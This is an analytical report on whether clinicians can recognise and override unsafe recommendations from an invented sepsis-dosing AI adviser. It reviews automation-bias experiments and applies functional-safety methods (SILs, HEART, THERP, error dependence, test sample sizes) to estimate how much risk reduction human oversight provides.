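A drill can show that a unit copes with the adviser switched off, but someone must first decide to switch it off, or at least to refuse a dose. Two claims in the sepsis adviser's assurance case cover that decision: the clinician can recognise unsafe advice in time (G2), and has the time and authority to act (G3). Researchers have tested recognition on a simulated intensive-care ward, in written sepsis cases and in several diagnostic tasks, with results that range from reassuring to alarming. The literature on time and authority contains more argument than measurement.

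### Extreme doses on a simulated ward

*Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) reports the experiment closest to the invented adviser. In a simulation suite at Imperial College London, 38 intensive-care physicians treated six patients with sepsis. The suite had a mannequin, a working monitor, a paper chart and a researcher playing the bedside nurse. For each patient, the physician chose a fluid rate and a dose of noradrenaline, a vasopressor, for the next hour. A screen then showed what the physician believed was an AI's recommendation, and the physician could revise both doses. Finally, the researchers asked whether the physician would stop the recommendation if a machine were about to carry it out.

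The researchers wrote all the recommendations. Each physician saw four safe ones and two unsafe ones, for a total of 228 trials, 76 of them with unsafe advice. The physicians said they would stop 83% of the unsafe recommendations (95% confidence interval 75% to 91%) and 29% of the safe ones.

In the abstract, the share of unsafe advice that clinicians "rejected" is higher, at 92%, because it includes cases where physicians would have let the recommendation through but asked for a senior colleague's opinion. The researchers assume that a senior would have stopped such extreme doses, which is probably right, but the experiment did not test this. Junior physicians asked for a second opinion far more often than senior ones (70% against 28%). The lower figure is the better guide for a night when the only senior doctor is busy with another emergency.

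Even 83% is probably too high for everyday use, for several reasons:

- The unsafe doses were extreme. Festor and colleagues acknowledge that this could make clinicians look better at stopping bad advice than they are.
- The physicians had no time pressure. The researchers allowed about seven minutes per patient, and nobody else needed attention.
- The researchers told them that the tool had done well on past records but that nobody had tested it prospectively, meaning on new patients. This invites suspicion, and staff who had used an adviser for a year would have less reason to feel it.
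- The stop was hypothetical. The physicians only had to answer a question, and the question itself reminded them that stopping was possible.
- A third of the advice was unsafe. The retrained AI Clinician's rate was about 2%, and people who seldom meet an error probably look for one less carefully.

However, a clinician with a real patient might notice an error that the physicians in the simulation missed, because a mannequin cannot show swollen legs or change over several hours.

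It is hard to know how much the 29% matters, because the physicians chose widely different doses for the same patient before they saw any advice. Some may have stopped a safe recommendation only because they preferred another safe dose. But a clinician who often does this gets little benefit from the adviser and will occasionally replace a good dose with a worse one.

### What the physicians looked at

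Manufacturers often add explanations to AI advice in the hope that clinicians will use them to find mistakes. Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024), in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, tested this hope by analysing the gaze of 19 physicians who wore eye-tracking glasses in the simulation. The screen showed four explanations beside each recommendation:

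- the inputs that had influenced it most;
- the past cases that had influenced it most;
- its predicted effect on the risk of death;
- how much better it scored than other doses.

Festor and colleagues counted fixations, the moments when the eye rests on one spot. Physicians made an average of 962 fixations on the AI screen when the advice was unsafe and 704 when it was safe. Almost all of the difference came from looking at the recommendation. The individual explanations received 94 fixations with unsafe advice and 75 with safe advice, which was not a significant difference. Physicians also did not look back more at the chart, monitor or mannequin after seeing an unsafe dose.

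The physicians seem to have mostly recognised a bad dose because it was far from the one they had just chosen, without investigating further. This works for an extreme dose, but a moderately wrong one stands out less, and catching it may require the checking that these physicians skipped. The evidence is limited, though. With only 19 physicians, the study could easily have missed a real difference in attention to the explanations, and it cannot separate the effects of the four explanations because they were shown together.

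The physicians rated the explanations highly, at 3.2 on a scale from 0 to 4, but their rating of each type of explanation was unrelated to how much they looked at that type. A hospital that asks its staff whether the adviser's explanations are useful will therefore learn little about whether the explanations help anyone catch an error.

### Advice that is poor but not extreme

Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, studied more ordinary errors. Their system finds past patients who resemble the current one and recommends the treatment with the lowest death rate among them. In the records of 6,928 patients, its recommendations looked better overall than the clinicians' decisions, but not in some kinds of complex case, such as patients with abnormal results in many organ systems.

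The researchers wrote up six complex cases from real records and recruited 228 US critical-care physicians. For each case, the physician chose one of 14 to 16 combinations of fluid and vasopressor treatment for the next four hours. Five sepsis experts had scored every combination without seeing the AI's advice, and the researchers called the top-scoring ones optimal. The researchers randomly assigned each physician to one form of advice and withheld it for one case to see how physicians did unaided.

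| Advice shown | Optimal decisions | Optimal decisions if physicians had always followed the advice (simulated) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | – |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Two or three options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| One to three options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

Physicians who saw one recommendation clearly did not follow it blindly, or they would have chosen optimally only 31.8% of the time. But that rate is easy to beat. Comparing them with unaided physicians is a better test of whether the advice helped, and that difference, about nine percentage points, was not statistically significant. The safest reading is that the advice, which was mostly poor, did not make these physicians' choices worse.

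Physicians who saw the advice chose exactly the recommended treatment in 26.8% of decisions, while unaided physicians chose that same treatment in 8.0%. The advice did not have significantly less influence when it was poor. Physicians seem to have avoided many poor decisions by following part of the advice and changing the rest, for example by accepting the fluid plan and adjusting the vasopressor. When the advice was poor, treatments close to the recommended one were far more often optimal than treatments further from it.

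Sivaraman and colleagues call this "advice adaptation". On the invented unit it would count as an override, because the clinician replaces the recommended dose. If a log recorded only "accepted" or "rejected", no one could tell from it whether a nurse had improved the recommended dose or discarded it.

The experiment provides less evidence about danger to patients. The experts thought at least three treatments in each case were somewhat likely to help, so a physician could miss the optimal one without harming anyone. The physicians were also mostly academics who had volunteered for a study of AI, and they made their decisions on paper, in a median of 106 seconds per case.

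### Trials with planted errors

Results look worse in diagnosis, where researchers can plant an error and know the right answer. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult suggestions from ChatGPT. For half the physicians, the researchers had put errors into three of the six suggestions.

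Physicians who received the flawed suggestions scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9% for the others, an adjusted difference of 14.0 percentage points. They also named the right diagnosis first less often (76.1% against 90.5%). Since only half of the cases contained errors, the reasoning score on those cases may have fallen by about 28 points, twice the average difference. About 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

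But the trial had no group without AI. The comparison group received correct suggestions, which probably raised their scores. The trial therefore shows how much worse physicians scored with wrong advice than with correct advice. It cannot show that the misled physicians did worse than they would have alone.

Two imaging studies show more clearly who is misled. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), nine readers looked at 20 brain scans with and without AI. The AI sometimes marked an aneurysm (a bulge in an artery) that was not there.

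| Readers | Mammograms rated correctly: right advice → wrong advice | Scans rated unremarkable: no AI → false AI finding |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% → 19.8% | 63.3% → 23.3% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% → 24.8% | 60.0% → 46.7% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% → 45.5% | 63.3% → 63.3% |

The aneurysm study includes a baseline without AI, which the Pakistani trial lacks, and it shows that a false AI finding can make inexperienced readers perform worse than they would with no AI. The performance of its very experienced readers did not change, but that result rests on 30 readings by a few people. In the mammogram experiment, even very experienced radiologists were wrong more than half the time when the advice was wrong.

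### Why the results differ

The physicians in Festor's simulation stopped most of the bad advice, while the radiologists in Dratsch's experiment followed most of it. This is probably partly because Festor's physicians had to choose a dose before they saw the AI's. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) describes a similar effect in pathologists, who were reluctant to accept AI suggestions, correct or incorrect, that contradicted their first assessment. A prior opinion therefore helps clinicians reject bad advice but also makes them less likely to accept good advice, which may help explain why Festor's physicians stopped 29% of the safe recommendations.

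Some errors are also easier to check than others. A physician can compare a noradrenaline dose with the usual range in seconds, but a radiologist who doubts a mammogram rating can only re-examine the same ambiguous image. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a 2026 review of medical education, reports that people defer to an AI more when its output is harder to verify.

The two groups also differed in how much reason they had to trust the AI. Dratsch's radiologists had just seen their system get ten cases right in a row, while Festor's physicians had heard that nobody had tested theirs on new patients.

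Not every imaging experiment finds heavy reliance. *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (2026) contrasts its results with those of Küper and colleagues, whose 223 dermatologists, specialists doing a familiar task, relied little on AI when they classified images. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a 2026 review, found over-reliance or a related bias in 10 of 57 studies. In others, clinicians instead dismissed alerts or lost trust sharply after seeing the AI make a mistake.

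No single detection rate fits every system, so a hospital has to work out which experiments its own system resembles. The invented adviser shows its dose before the clinician has chosen one, many of its errors would be moderate, and after some months it would have a long record of reasonable advice. A dose is easier to check than a mammogram, but in these respects the adviser is closer to the mammogram experiment than to Festor's simulation, so the hospital would be unwise to assume that the simulation's 83% applies to its own system.

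### Noticing an error and following it anyway

A clinician can also judge a case correctly and still follow the AI's wrong advice. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026), residents (doctors in specialist training) sorted breast imaging cases into standard categories of suspicion and separately chose what to do next. When the AI's estimate was wrong but the resident chose the right category, the resident still changed the plan to follow the AI in 19.4% of cases. Residents chose the wrong category but the right plan in only 4.3% of evaluations.

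The 2026 pilot study on primary care cases found something similar in a group made up mostly of nurses. On average, participants trusted incorrect recommendations less than correct ones, but they still accepted half of the incorrect ones. The researchers suggest that people may accept a recommendation because it looks plausible, saves effort or is hard to check.

This finding matters for the sepsis adviser because nurses would confirm many of its orders, and both sepsis experiments tested only physicians. The pilot study was small and used short written cases, so its 50% figure should not be used as an estimate for intensive care. But it suggests that the hospital should include nurses as well as doctors in its simulated shifts, and record which orders they confirm, regardless of what they say about the advice afterwards.

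The hospital also cannot assume that misled staff will feel unsure and ask for help. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* (2026), clinicians were right 62.5% of the time when the software suggested the correct diagnosis and 40.0% when it suggested a wrong one, but their confidence did not depend on whether the software was right. Festor's physicians did better, wanting a second opinion in 40% of trials before they saw any advice and in 57% after they saw an unsafe recommendation. The extreme doses may again explain the difference.

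### Too many recommendations, too little time

In *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support*, Darla, Miltz and colleagues (2026) surveyed 57 emergency and critical-care clinicians at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta. Three-quarters said they would trust AI advice about a stable patient, but only 44% said so about a critically ill one. Seventy-nine percent agreed that relying too heavily on AI puts patients at risk.

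Clinicians who say in a questionnaire that they are wary of AI advice may still rely on it during a busy shift. The pathologists in *Stuck on Suggestions* relied more on the AI under time pressure, and their performance fell by more than the shortage of time alone would explain. The sickest patients also leave staff the least time to think, so clinicians may depend on the AI most when treating them, even though they say they trust it least in those cases.

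The number of recommendations adds to the problem. Clinicians see so many drug-interaction alerts that they learn to dismiss them unread, a habit known as alert fatigue. Staff could stop reading the adviser's recommendations for the same reason, though they would then be more likely to confirm them than to dismiss them.

For ten patients, the invented adviser would make 120 recommendations in a twelve-hour night. Two or three would be unsafe if it erred at the AI Clinician's rate. Suppose staff rejected 29% of the safe recommendations, as the physicians in Festor's study did, and each rejection took two minutes. They would make about 34 unnecessary rejections, which would take more than an hour. A tired nurse might correctly decide that most of this work is pointless, then stop checking and miss the unsafe recommendations.

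Some hospital leaders doubt that they can rely on people to check AI. In Becker's Hospital Review's *As AI identifies more at-risk patients, health systems face a capacity challenge*, Sri Adusumalli, the chief health information officer of Penn Medicine, says that people are "terrible at vigilance of algorithms" and that there are not enough of them anyway. Michael Pfeffer of Stanford Health Care would calculate how many extra staff a tool needs before introducing it. He was talking about follow-up appointments and scans, but a hospital could also calculate how much time its nurses need to check doses.

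### Authority and blame

Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop* summarises a 2026 commentary that sets four conditions for effective human judgement: knowledge of the system, time to assess its output, authority to challenge it, and a practical way to intervene. Authority depends partly on written policy, but policy alone would not have helped two of the physicians in Festor's simulation, who were already allowed to stop the AI.

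Each physician saw two unsafe recommendations. For one of them, the actor playing the nurse followed a script and tried up to three times to persuade the physician not to stop it. Two of the 38 physicians, both junior, were persuaded to let through an unsafe recommendation they had decided to stop. Two people are too few to support a reliable rate, but they show that a colleague can talk someone out of a correct override. The pressure could easily be stronger on a real unit, where it might come from a senior doctor.

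Festor and colleagues point out that intensive-care doctors usually set a target, such as a blood pressure, rather than an exact dose for each hour, and the bedside nurse adjusts the dose within a range to reach it. If an AI adviser recommends an exact hourly dose, this routine adjustment becomes an override. If the unit then requires a doctor's permission to depart from the recommendation, the nurse has less authority than before. The policy in the assurance case should therefore preserve the nurse's existing range, and the records should show how often nurses had to ask for permission and how long they waited.

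Fear of blame can discourage an override even when policy allows it. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon et al., 2026), an essay in The BMJ, describes a hypothetical case in which an AI flags a thyroid nodule as probable cancer but the doctor thinks it is a harmless cyst. Following the AI may lead to an unnecessary biopsy, but a doctor who overrides it has to document and justify the decision, and may be liable if the AI turns out to be right.

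Following the advice does not protect clinicians legally either. Lawton, Morgan and colleagues (2024) argue in *Clinicians risk becoming 'liability sinks' for artificial intelligence* that clinicians can end up taking the legal blame for an AI's mistakes. As they describe the law of England and Wales, a patient who sues the software company has to prove that the product was defective, which is difficult and expensive when the product is an opaque model. It is also unclear whether the 1987 product liability law covers software sold without hardware. A negligence claim against the clinician needs less evidence. The hospital would usually pay, but only after the clinician was found to be at fault.

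Liability on its own therefore gives a nurse no clear reason to prefer accepting or rejecting the advice, since she could be blamed for either. The extra work of justifying a rejection could make her more likely to accept, which is another reason for the invented unit not to demand a written explanation for every rejection. Lawton and colleagues think fear of blame might also lead clinicians to switch the AI off altogether, but they do not measure how often it changes a decision.

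### Should safety rest on the clinician at all?

Toro-Tobon and colleagues argue that clinicians do not reliably notice wrong advice and act on it. They say that regulators who want clinicians to review AI output are assuming that people already short of time and attention can care for patients and also reliably catch the errors of complex software. The experiments largely support them. Physicians let through about one in six extreme doses even under favourable conditions, and many readers followed most of the wrong advice when conditions were less favourable.

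*Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop* offers a partial reply. Hospitals can provide its four conditions, and the commentary proposes building them in from the purchase of a system to its retirement. On this view, a hospital that finds oversight is poor should improve these conditions before it stops relying on clinicians for oversight. The reply is fair as long as the hospital then tests whether the improvements worked.

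Some evidence suggests that clinicians can notice wrong advice and act on it. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 72 physicians to see ChatGPT's suggestions, half of which contained planted errors, either alone or with two cues. One cue gave ChatGPT's general accuracy on benchmark tests. The other was a traffic light for each case, based on three other language models' ratings of the suggestion's accuracy. Physicians who saw the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those who didn't (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

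A similar traffic light might help the sepsis adviser's users concentrate on doubtful doses. It would not help with fluid that nobody charted, because every model would miss it. It could even make things worse if a nurse who doubted a dose saw a green light and confirmed the dose.

Lawton and colleagues object to the design of such systems as well as to the law. They argue that a clinician who can only accept or replace a recommendation becomes a check on the machine and contributes little of what clinicians do best, such as taking account of the patient's circumstances and wishes. They would prefer an AI that predicts the effects of each treatment and leaves the choice to the clinician and patient. This is attractive in principle, but in Sivaraman's experiment, physicians who saw several options with estimated risks did no better than unaided physicians, and some found the opposing suggestions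 frustrating. Their decisions were also not significantly worse than those of physicians who saw one recommendation, so the experiment does not settle which design is better. The proposal also relies on a discussion that patients on ventilators can rarely join.

Another objection is that the clinician may make good advice worse. Medical Economics reported in August 2026 on a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments in several fields. It found that combining people and AI improved results when the people were better at the task, but that a human check lowered results when the AI was better. *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026) notes that on complex reasoning tasks, AI alone can outperform doctors using the same AI.

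These comparisons concern average performance, but an override exists mainly to prevent the rare dose that could kill someone. A clinician who makes the average dose slightly worse might still be worth having if she stops a tenfold error. That depends on how much harm her unnecessary overrides do, which the sepsis experiments have not measured. In complex sepsis cases, at least, the AI that Sivaraman and colleagues tested did worse than the physicians, so it is not yet an example of a machine that would do better unsupervised.

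Abulibdeh and colleagues (2026) argue in *Who's really in the loop?*, a Lancet article, that human oversight is more "symbolic reassurance" than protection. They cite the limits on clinicians' time, and also argue that AI can spread existing inequalities on a large scale and that a single reviewer will not see harms that fall on particular groups of patients. Their objection is the hardest to answer at the bedside. If the adviser recommended slightly too little vasopressor for women over 80, each dose would look reasonable, and no nurse would have grounds to reject any of them. The hospital could find the error only by comparing doses and outcomes across hundreds of patients.

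## How much risk reduction can be credited to the clinician?

Functional safety engineers would want to express the results of these experiments as a risk reduction factor. If the invented sepsis adviser makes 200 unsafe recommendations a year and clinicians let 20 through, the override has cut unsafe doses tenfold, and an engineer would credit it with a factor of ten. Engineers at process plants routinely calculate this factor for valves and shutdown systems, and sometimes for people.

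### Safety integrity levels

IEC 61508 grades protective functions into four safety integrity levels (SILs). For a function that is rarely needed, the grade depends on the probability of failure on demand, which is the chance that the function does not work on an occasion when it is needed. The risk reduction factor is 1 divided by that probability. Lundteigen (2026), in *Functional Safety*, sets out the ranges:

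| SIL | Probability of failure on demand | Risk reduction factor | Dangerous failures per hour, for functions needed once a year or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10 to 100 | 0.000001 to 0.00001 |
| 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 100 to 1,000 | 0.0000001 to 0.000001 |
| 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 1,000 to 10,000 | 0.00000001 to 0.0000001 |
| 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10,000 to 100,000 | 0.000000001 to 0.00000001 |

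Engineers divide the risk reduction they need among several protections. In one of Lundteigen's examples, a valve closes unexpectedly once a year, pressure builds up in a tank, and the plant needs to reduce that risk by a factor of 1,000. An electronic shutdown that reduces the risk by a factor of 100 and a mechanical relief valve that reduces it by a factor of 10 are enough together, because 100 × 10 = 1,000. But engineers can multiply the factors only if the two protections fail independently.

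A low failure rate is not enough to claim a SIL. The standard also sets requirements for design, software, procedures and competence, which get stricter at higher levels. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (Adler and Klaes, 2022) explains that these requirements exist because the target probabilities cover only random hardware faults. The standard treats every software fault as a systematic failure, which recurs whenever the same conditions do. Many of the clinician's failures are also systematic. A nurse who relies on a chart that omits fluid losses will miss the resulting error every time, however alert she is.

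Lundteigen writes that the current edition of IEC 61508, from 2010, does not permit AI. This need not rule out the clinician's override, because a person provides the protection that the AI makes necessary. The restriction would matter if the hospital added a second AI to flag doubtful doses and wanted a SIL for it. Adler and Klaes put the error rate of typical machine-learning classifiers between 1 in 10 and 1 in 1,000, well short of SIL 4. They recommend assurance cases partly because AI can rarely meet targets of this kind.

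### The factor-of-ten convention

Engineers at process plants have long had to decide how much to rely on an operator to respond to an alarm. HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, says engineers typically assume a 0.1 probability that the operator fails to take the correct action, even in a well-designed system. With exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training, and regular monitoring of all three, a probability of 0.01 may be achievable, but no lower.

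HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions* uses the same boundary to decide which rules apply. A plant can claim a risk reduction factor of up to 10 for an alarm and the operator's response under fairly light requirements. It can claim more, but then the alarm and the operator become part of a safety instrumented system, which needs much better evidence and has to follow the much stricter standard IEC 61511.

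Practice varies more than the guidance suggests. *Using Alarms As An Independent Layer of Protection* (2013) reports that some practitioners give the operator no credit, while others claim more than a factor of ten. *Evaluating Human Response to An Alarm for LOPA or Safety Studies* (2010) describes a tool for checking whether an alarm deserves even a factor of ten. The tool considers how quickly the operator must respond and how long the decision and corrective action take, then the conditions that affect performance.

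The conditions behind the convention are hard to meet in intensive care. HSE cites industry guidance that a safety-related alarm should be easy to tell apart from others and stay in view. The operator should have a written response that is "simple, obvious and invariant". The sepsis adviser's unsafe recommendations come with no alarm and look like its safe ones, and the right response depends on the patient. If a trained operator with a clear alarm gets credit for reducing risk by a factor of ten, a nurse who has to discover the problem herself should probably get less.

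The protection must also be independent of whatever caused the problem. Process Improvement Institute (2011), a consultancy, lists this among its conditions for crediting a person. Under the other conditions, the person must be able to act fast enough and stay in practice, and there must be proof of the claimed failure rate. The nurse is only partly independent if she reads the same chart as the adviser and cancels its orders through the same software.

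Process plants have a rule for a similar situation. IEC (2003), an edition of IEC 61511 that has since been replaced, credits an ordinary control system with reducing risk by a factor of less than 10, and warns that part of the same system may have caused the event. Slides by the Health and Safety Laboratory (2016) include operator actions in the definition of that control system. Under that definition, a plant could not claim one factor of ten for its ordinary controls and another for the person using them. A hospital should be equally wary of crediting the order queue and the nurse separately.

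### Where human error probabilities come from

When a plant has no record of how often its operators fail, it can estimate the probability with a human reliability method. THERP and HEART are two of the best known.

Alan Swain and Henry Guttmann developed THERP (Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction) for nuclear power plants and set it out in a 1983 handbook. The analyst breaks a task into small steps, such as reading a gauge or choosing a switch, and looks up a basic error probability for each. The analyst then adjusts these probabilities for conditions such as stress and inexperience, allows for chances to notice and correct a mistake, and combines the steps in an event tree, a diagram of the possible sequences of success and failure.

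HEART, the Human Error Assessment and Reduction Technique, is quicker. Jeremy Williams introduced it in the mid-1980s. The analyst matches the whole task to one of a few general types, each with its own basic error probability, and then multiplies this for every condition that makes errors more likely. Each condition has a maximum multiplier, and the analyst judges what proportion of its full effect applies:

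adjusted probability = basic probability × [(maximum multiplier − 1) × proportion + 1]

In the illustration, an analyst might treat checking a dose as a fairly simple task done quickly or with little attention, for which HEART gives an error probability of 0.09. A shortage of time can multiply this by up to 11. If the analyst thinks 20% of that effect applies, the result is 0.09 × 3 = 0.27. At 50%, it doubles to 0.09 × 6 = 0.54, and two competent analysts could easily disagree about which percentage to use. HSE warns that methods such as HEART need experts to apply them and are subject to user error.

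Both methods also lack data on clinicians reviewing AI advice. Swain and Guttmann used some records and simulator results from nuclear and other industrial work, but many of their figures rest on expert judgement. Williams relied mainly on published human-factors research. HEART's lowest figure, 0.00002, applies when an automated system gives the person an accurate interpretation of the situation, but an override is needed when that interpretation is wrong.

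These methods can still help a hospital see which conditions matter most, such as time pressure or an unfamiliar screen. HSE considers a qualitative approach to human factors sufficient for most industries and suggests numbers only for some major hazards.

### A figure for the sepsis adviser

The simulation by Festor and colleagues gives a more direct estimate. Their physicians stopped 83% of unsafe recommendations and missed 17%, so the risk reduction factor is 1/0.17, or about 6. The confidence interval of 75% to 91% gives a range of about 4 to 11. The central estimate falls short of SIL 1, and only the top of the range reaches it.

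Counting requests for a senior opinion as stops raises the 83% to 92% and the risk reduction factor to about 12. That is within the range for SIL 1, but only if the senior doctor always steps in.

Suppose the adviser makes 10,000 recommendations a year, 2% of them unsafe, and clinicians respond as they did in the simulation. They also stopped 29% of safe recommendations there. (Ten patients who used the adviser all year would receive nearly nine times as many recommendations.)

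| Illustration | Unsafe recommendations | Safe recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 200 | 9,800 |
| Stopped | 166 | about 2,840 |
| Let through | 34 | about 6,960 |

Clinicians would stop about 17 safe recommendations for every unsafe one. At 200 demands a year, the relevant column of the SIL table is the hourly one. Thirty-four misses a year is about 0.004 an hour, nearly 400 times the upper limit for SIL 1. The low-demand figure looks fairly good only because it omits how often the adviser needs correcting.

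The factor of 6 also assumes that every replacement dose is safe. In Festor and colleagues' earlier study of patient records, about 2.2% of clinicians' own decisions were hazardous. At that rate, about 66 of the roughly 3,000 doses that clinicians choose after stopping the adviser would be hazardous. Adding the 34 unsafe recommendations that got through gives 100 unsafe doses, so the override would only halve the original 200. This estimate is rough because some of the hazardous doses in the records were probably deliberate, and a clinician who stops a safe recommendation may replace it with a very similar dose. But it shows that stopping safe recommendations could matter as much as failing to stop unsafe ones.

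None of these rates should transfer directly to a real ward, because the simulation's extreme doses and unhurried conditions probably made errors easier to catch. Each physician also made only one decision per patient. On a ward, a clinician who misses an error may notice it an hour later because the patient has got worse. She may also accept a series of slightly wrong doses because each differs little from the last.

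Staff who tire of needless stops would probably accept more recommendations of both kinds, so a hospital cannot assume that experience will lower the 29% stop rate without also lowering the 83% rate.

Reducing errors by a factor of 6, or about 83%, does not necessarily reduce harm by the same factor. If clinicians catch the most dangerous doses and miss the milder ones, they prevent more than 83% of the harm. The simulation cannot show this because all its unsafe doses were extreme.

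### Why multiplying the averages goes wrong

If every unsafe recommendation that clinicians fail to override harms the patient, the chance of harm from a recommendation is:

P(harm) = P(advice is wrong) × P(clinician does not override, given that the advice is wrong)

The second term equals the clinician's average miss rate only if the AI's errors are no harder to catch than errors in general. In practice, the AI and the clinician may both struggle with the same patients.

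Suppose 90% of patients are straightforward. For them, the AI is wrong 1% of the time and the clinician would miss 5% of its errors. The other 10% are hard, and for them the AI is wrong 20% of the time and the clinician would miss 50% of its errors. Averaged over all patients, the AI is wrong 2.9% of the time and the clinician's miss rate is 9.5%. Multiplying these averages gives a 0.28% chance of harm.

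The correct calculation treats each group separately:

- Straightforward patients contribute 0.9 × 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.045%.
- Hard patients contribute 0.1 × 0.20 × 0.50 = 1%.

The total is 1.05%, nearly four times the first answer. More than two-thirds of the AI's errors involve hard patients, so the clinician misses 36% of all its errors. The true risk reduction factor is therefore 2.8, whereas her average miss rate suggests a factor of more than 10, which would be enough for SIL 1.

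The two answers differ by about 0.77 percentage points, which is the covariance of the two error rates, a measure of how far they rise and fall together across patients. The covariance can also be negative. Suppose the AI is unchanged, but the clinician misses 10% of errors in the first group and 5% in the second, perhaps because the AI often gets things wrong that are obvious at the bedside. Her average miss rate is still 9.5%.

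| Illustration | Clinician's average miss rate | Chance of harm | True risk reduction factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician struggles with the same patients as the AI | 9.5% | 1.05% | 2.8 |
| Clinician's misses are unrelated to the AI's errors | 9.5% | 0.28% | 10.5 |
| Clinician does best where the AI does worst | 9.5% | 0.19% | 15 |

A test that planted errors evenly across patients would give the same result, 9.5%, in all three rows. To tell the rows apart, the hospital has to test clinicians on its adviser's real errors, in the patients for whom they occur. Festor and colleagues wrote their own unsafe recommendations, so their 83% does not show what share of a real system's errors physicians would stop.

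Functional safety has ways to deal with dependence. The 2003 edition of IEC 61511 requires an assessment of failures that could affect several layers of protection at once, or both a protection and the control system that creates the need for it. In one of Lundteigen's event trees, firefighters have a 90% chance of putting out a fire if the detection system works but 50% if it fails. A hospital could draw a similar tree for the sepsis adviser, with separate branches for accurate and inaccurate charts, but the probabilities for those branches are difficult to find.

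THERP has a rough correction for dependence between tasks or people, which the hospital could apply to a second nurse who checks each dose. If each nurse independently misses 17% of errors, both will miss the same error 2.9% of the time, which gives a risk reduction factor of about 35. THERP's formula for high dependence replaces the second nurse's miss rate, *N*, with (1 + *N*)/2, because she is likely to miss what her colleague missed. Her miss rate rises to 58.5%, so both nurses miss 9.9% of errors and the factor falls to about 10. The choice between independence and high dependence is again a matter of judgement, and it changes the factor more than threefold.

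### Lessons from computer-aided mammography

In the early 2000s, Lorenzo Strigini, Andrey Povyakalo and Eugenio Alberdi of City University London applied this reasoning to programs that marked suspicious areas on mammograms for a human reader, who decided whether to recall the patient. Earlier researchers had shown that separately written programs tend to fail on the same difficult inputs, so a backup program adds less protection than one would expect from its own failure rate. Strigini and colleagues extended the earlier researchers' models to a program paired with a person.

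For each type of case, their model uses three probabilities: that the program misses a cancer, that the reader misses it when the program has missed it, and that the reader misses it when the program has marked it. The difference between the last two shows how much the reader's chance of finding a cancer depends on whether the program marked it. If there is no difference for some type of case, improving the program on those cases will not help the reader find more cancers. If the difference is large, the reader provides little protection when the program fails.

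With the psychologist Peter Ayton, they also found evidence that the program could change how people read. Readers who used the program did worse on cancers it had failed to mark than readers who worked without it, and they seem to have been reassured by the missing mark. When this happens, a miss rate measured on readers working without the program is too low, even if it was measured on the right patients.

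In 2013 the group published a reanalysis of an earlier trial that had found no significant average effect of the program. The reanalysis suggested that the program had slightly helped less skilled readers with easier cancers and hindered the most skilled readers with difficult ones. These effects had largely cancelled out in the average.

The numbers from these studies are out of date because the programs were much weaker than current AI and read images from film. The model's structure still applies to the sepsis adviser, where a recommendation to leave the dose unchanged might be the equivalent of an unmarked cancer. A nurse who sees that recommendation may look less closely at a patient who needs more vasopressor.

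### How much credit to claim

A hospital without evidence about the errors its own adviser makes could more easily defend crediting the clinician with reducing risk by a factor of 2 or 3 than by a factor of 10. This is a judgement based on the weaknesses of the simulation and the effect of dependence in the worked example. The safest assumption is to give no credit for errors that come from missing data, because the clinician may have no way to notice them.

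The credit given to the clinician determines how much other protection the hospital needs. Suppose the hospital will accept at most two unsafe doses a year from the adviser's 200 unsafe recommendations, which requires reducing the risk by a factor of 100. If it credits the clinician with a factor of 6, its other protections must supply a factor of about 17, or about 33 if it credits her with 3.

A dose limit in the pump could supply part of this, since it works even if the nurse notices nothing. But it would mainly stop tenfold errors, which she is already likely to catch, and would let through a moderate excess of fluid, which she is more likely to miss. Multiplying the pump's risk reduction factor by the nurse's would overstate their combined protection, just as multiplying the average error rates did for the AI and the clinician.

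## Can testing establish a failure rate for the override?

To claim that clinicians reduce risk by a factor of 3, a hospital has to show that they miss no more than a third of the sepsis adviser's unsafe recommendations. A small test could show this. A factor of 100 requires a miss rate of 1% or less, and a realistic test of that claim would take so long that the adviser or the staff would probably change before it ended.

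### How many trials it takes

Suppose a hospital plants unsafe recommendations in a simulation and the staff reject every one. They may still have been lucky. If their true miss rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of *n* rejections in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

If the true miss rate were any higher, a perfect result would occur less than one time in twenty.

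| Miss rate to rule out | Risk reduction factor | Trials needed with no misses | Trials needed with one miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 33% | 3 | 8 | 13 |
| Above 10% | 10 | 29 | 46 |
| Above 1% | 100 | 299 | 473 |
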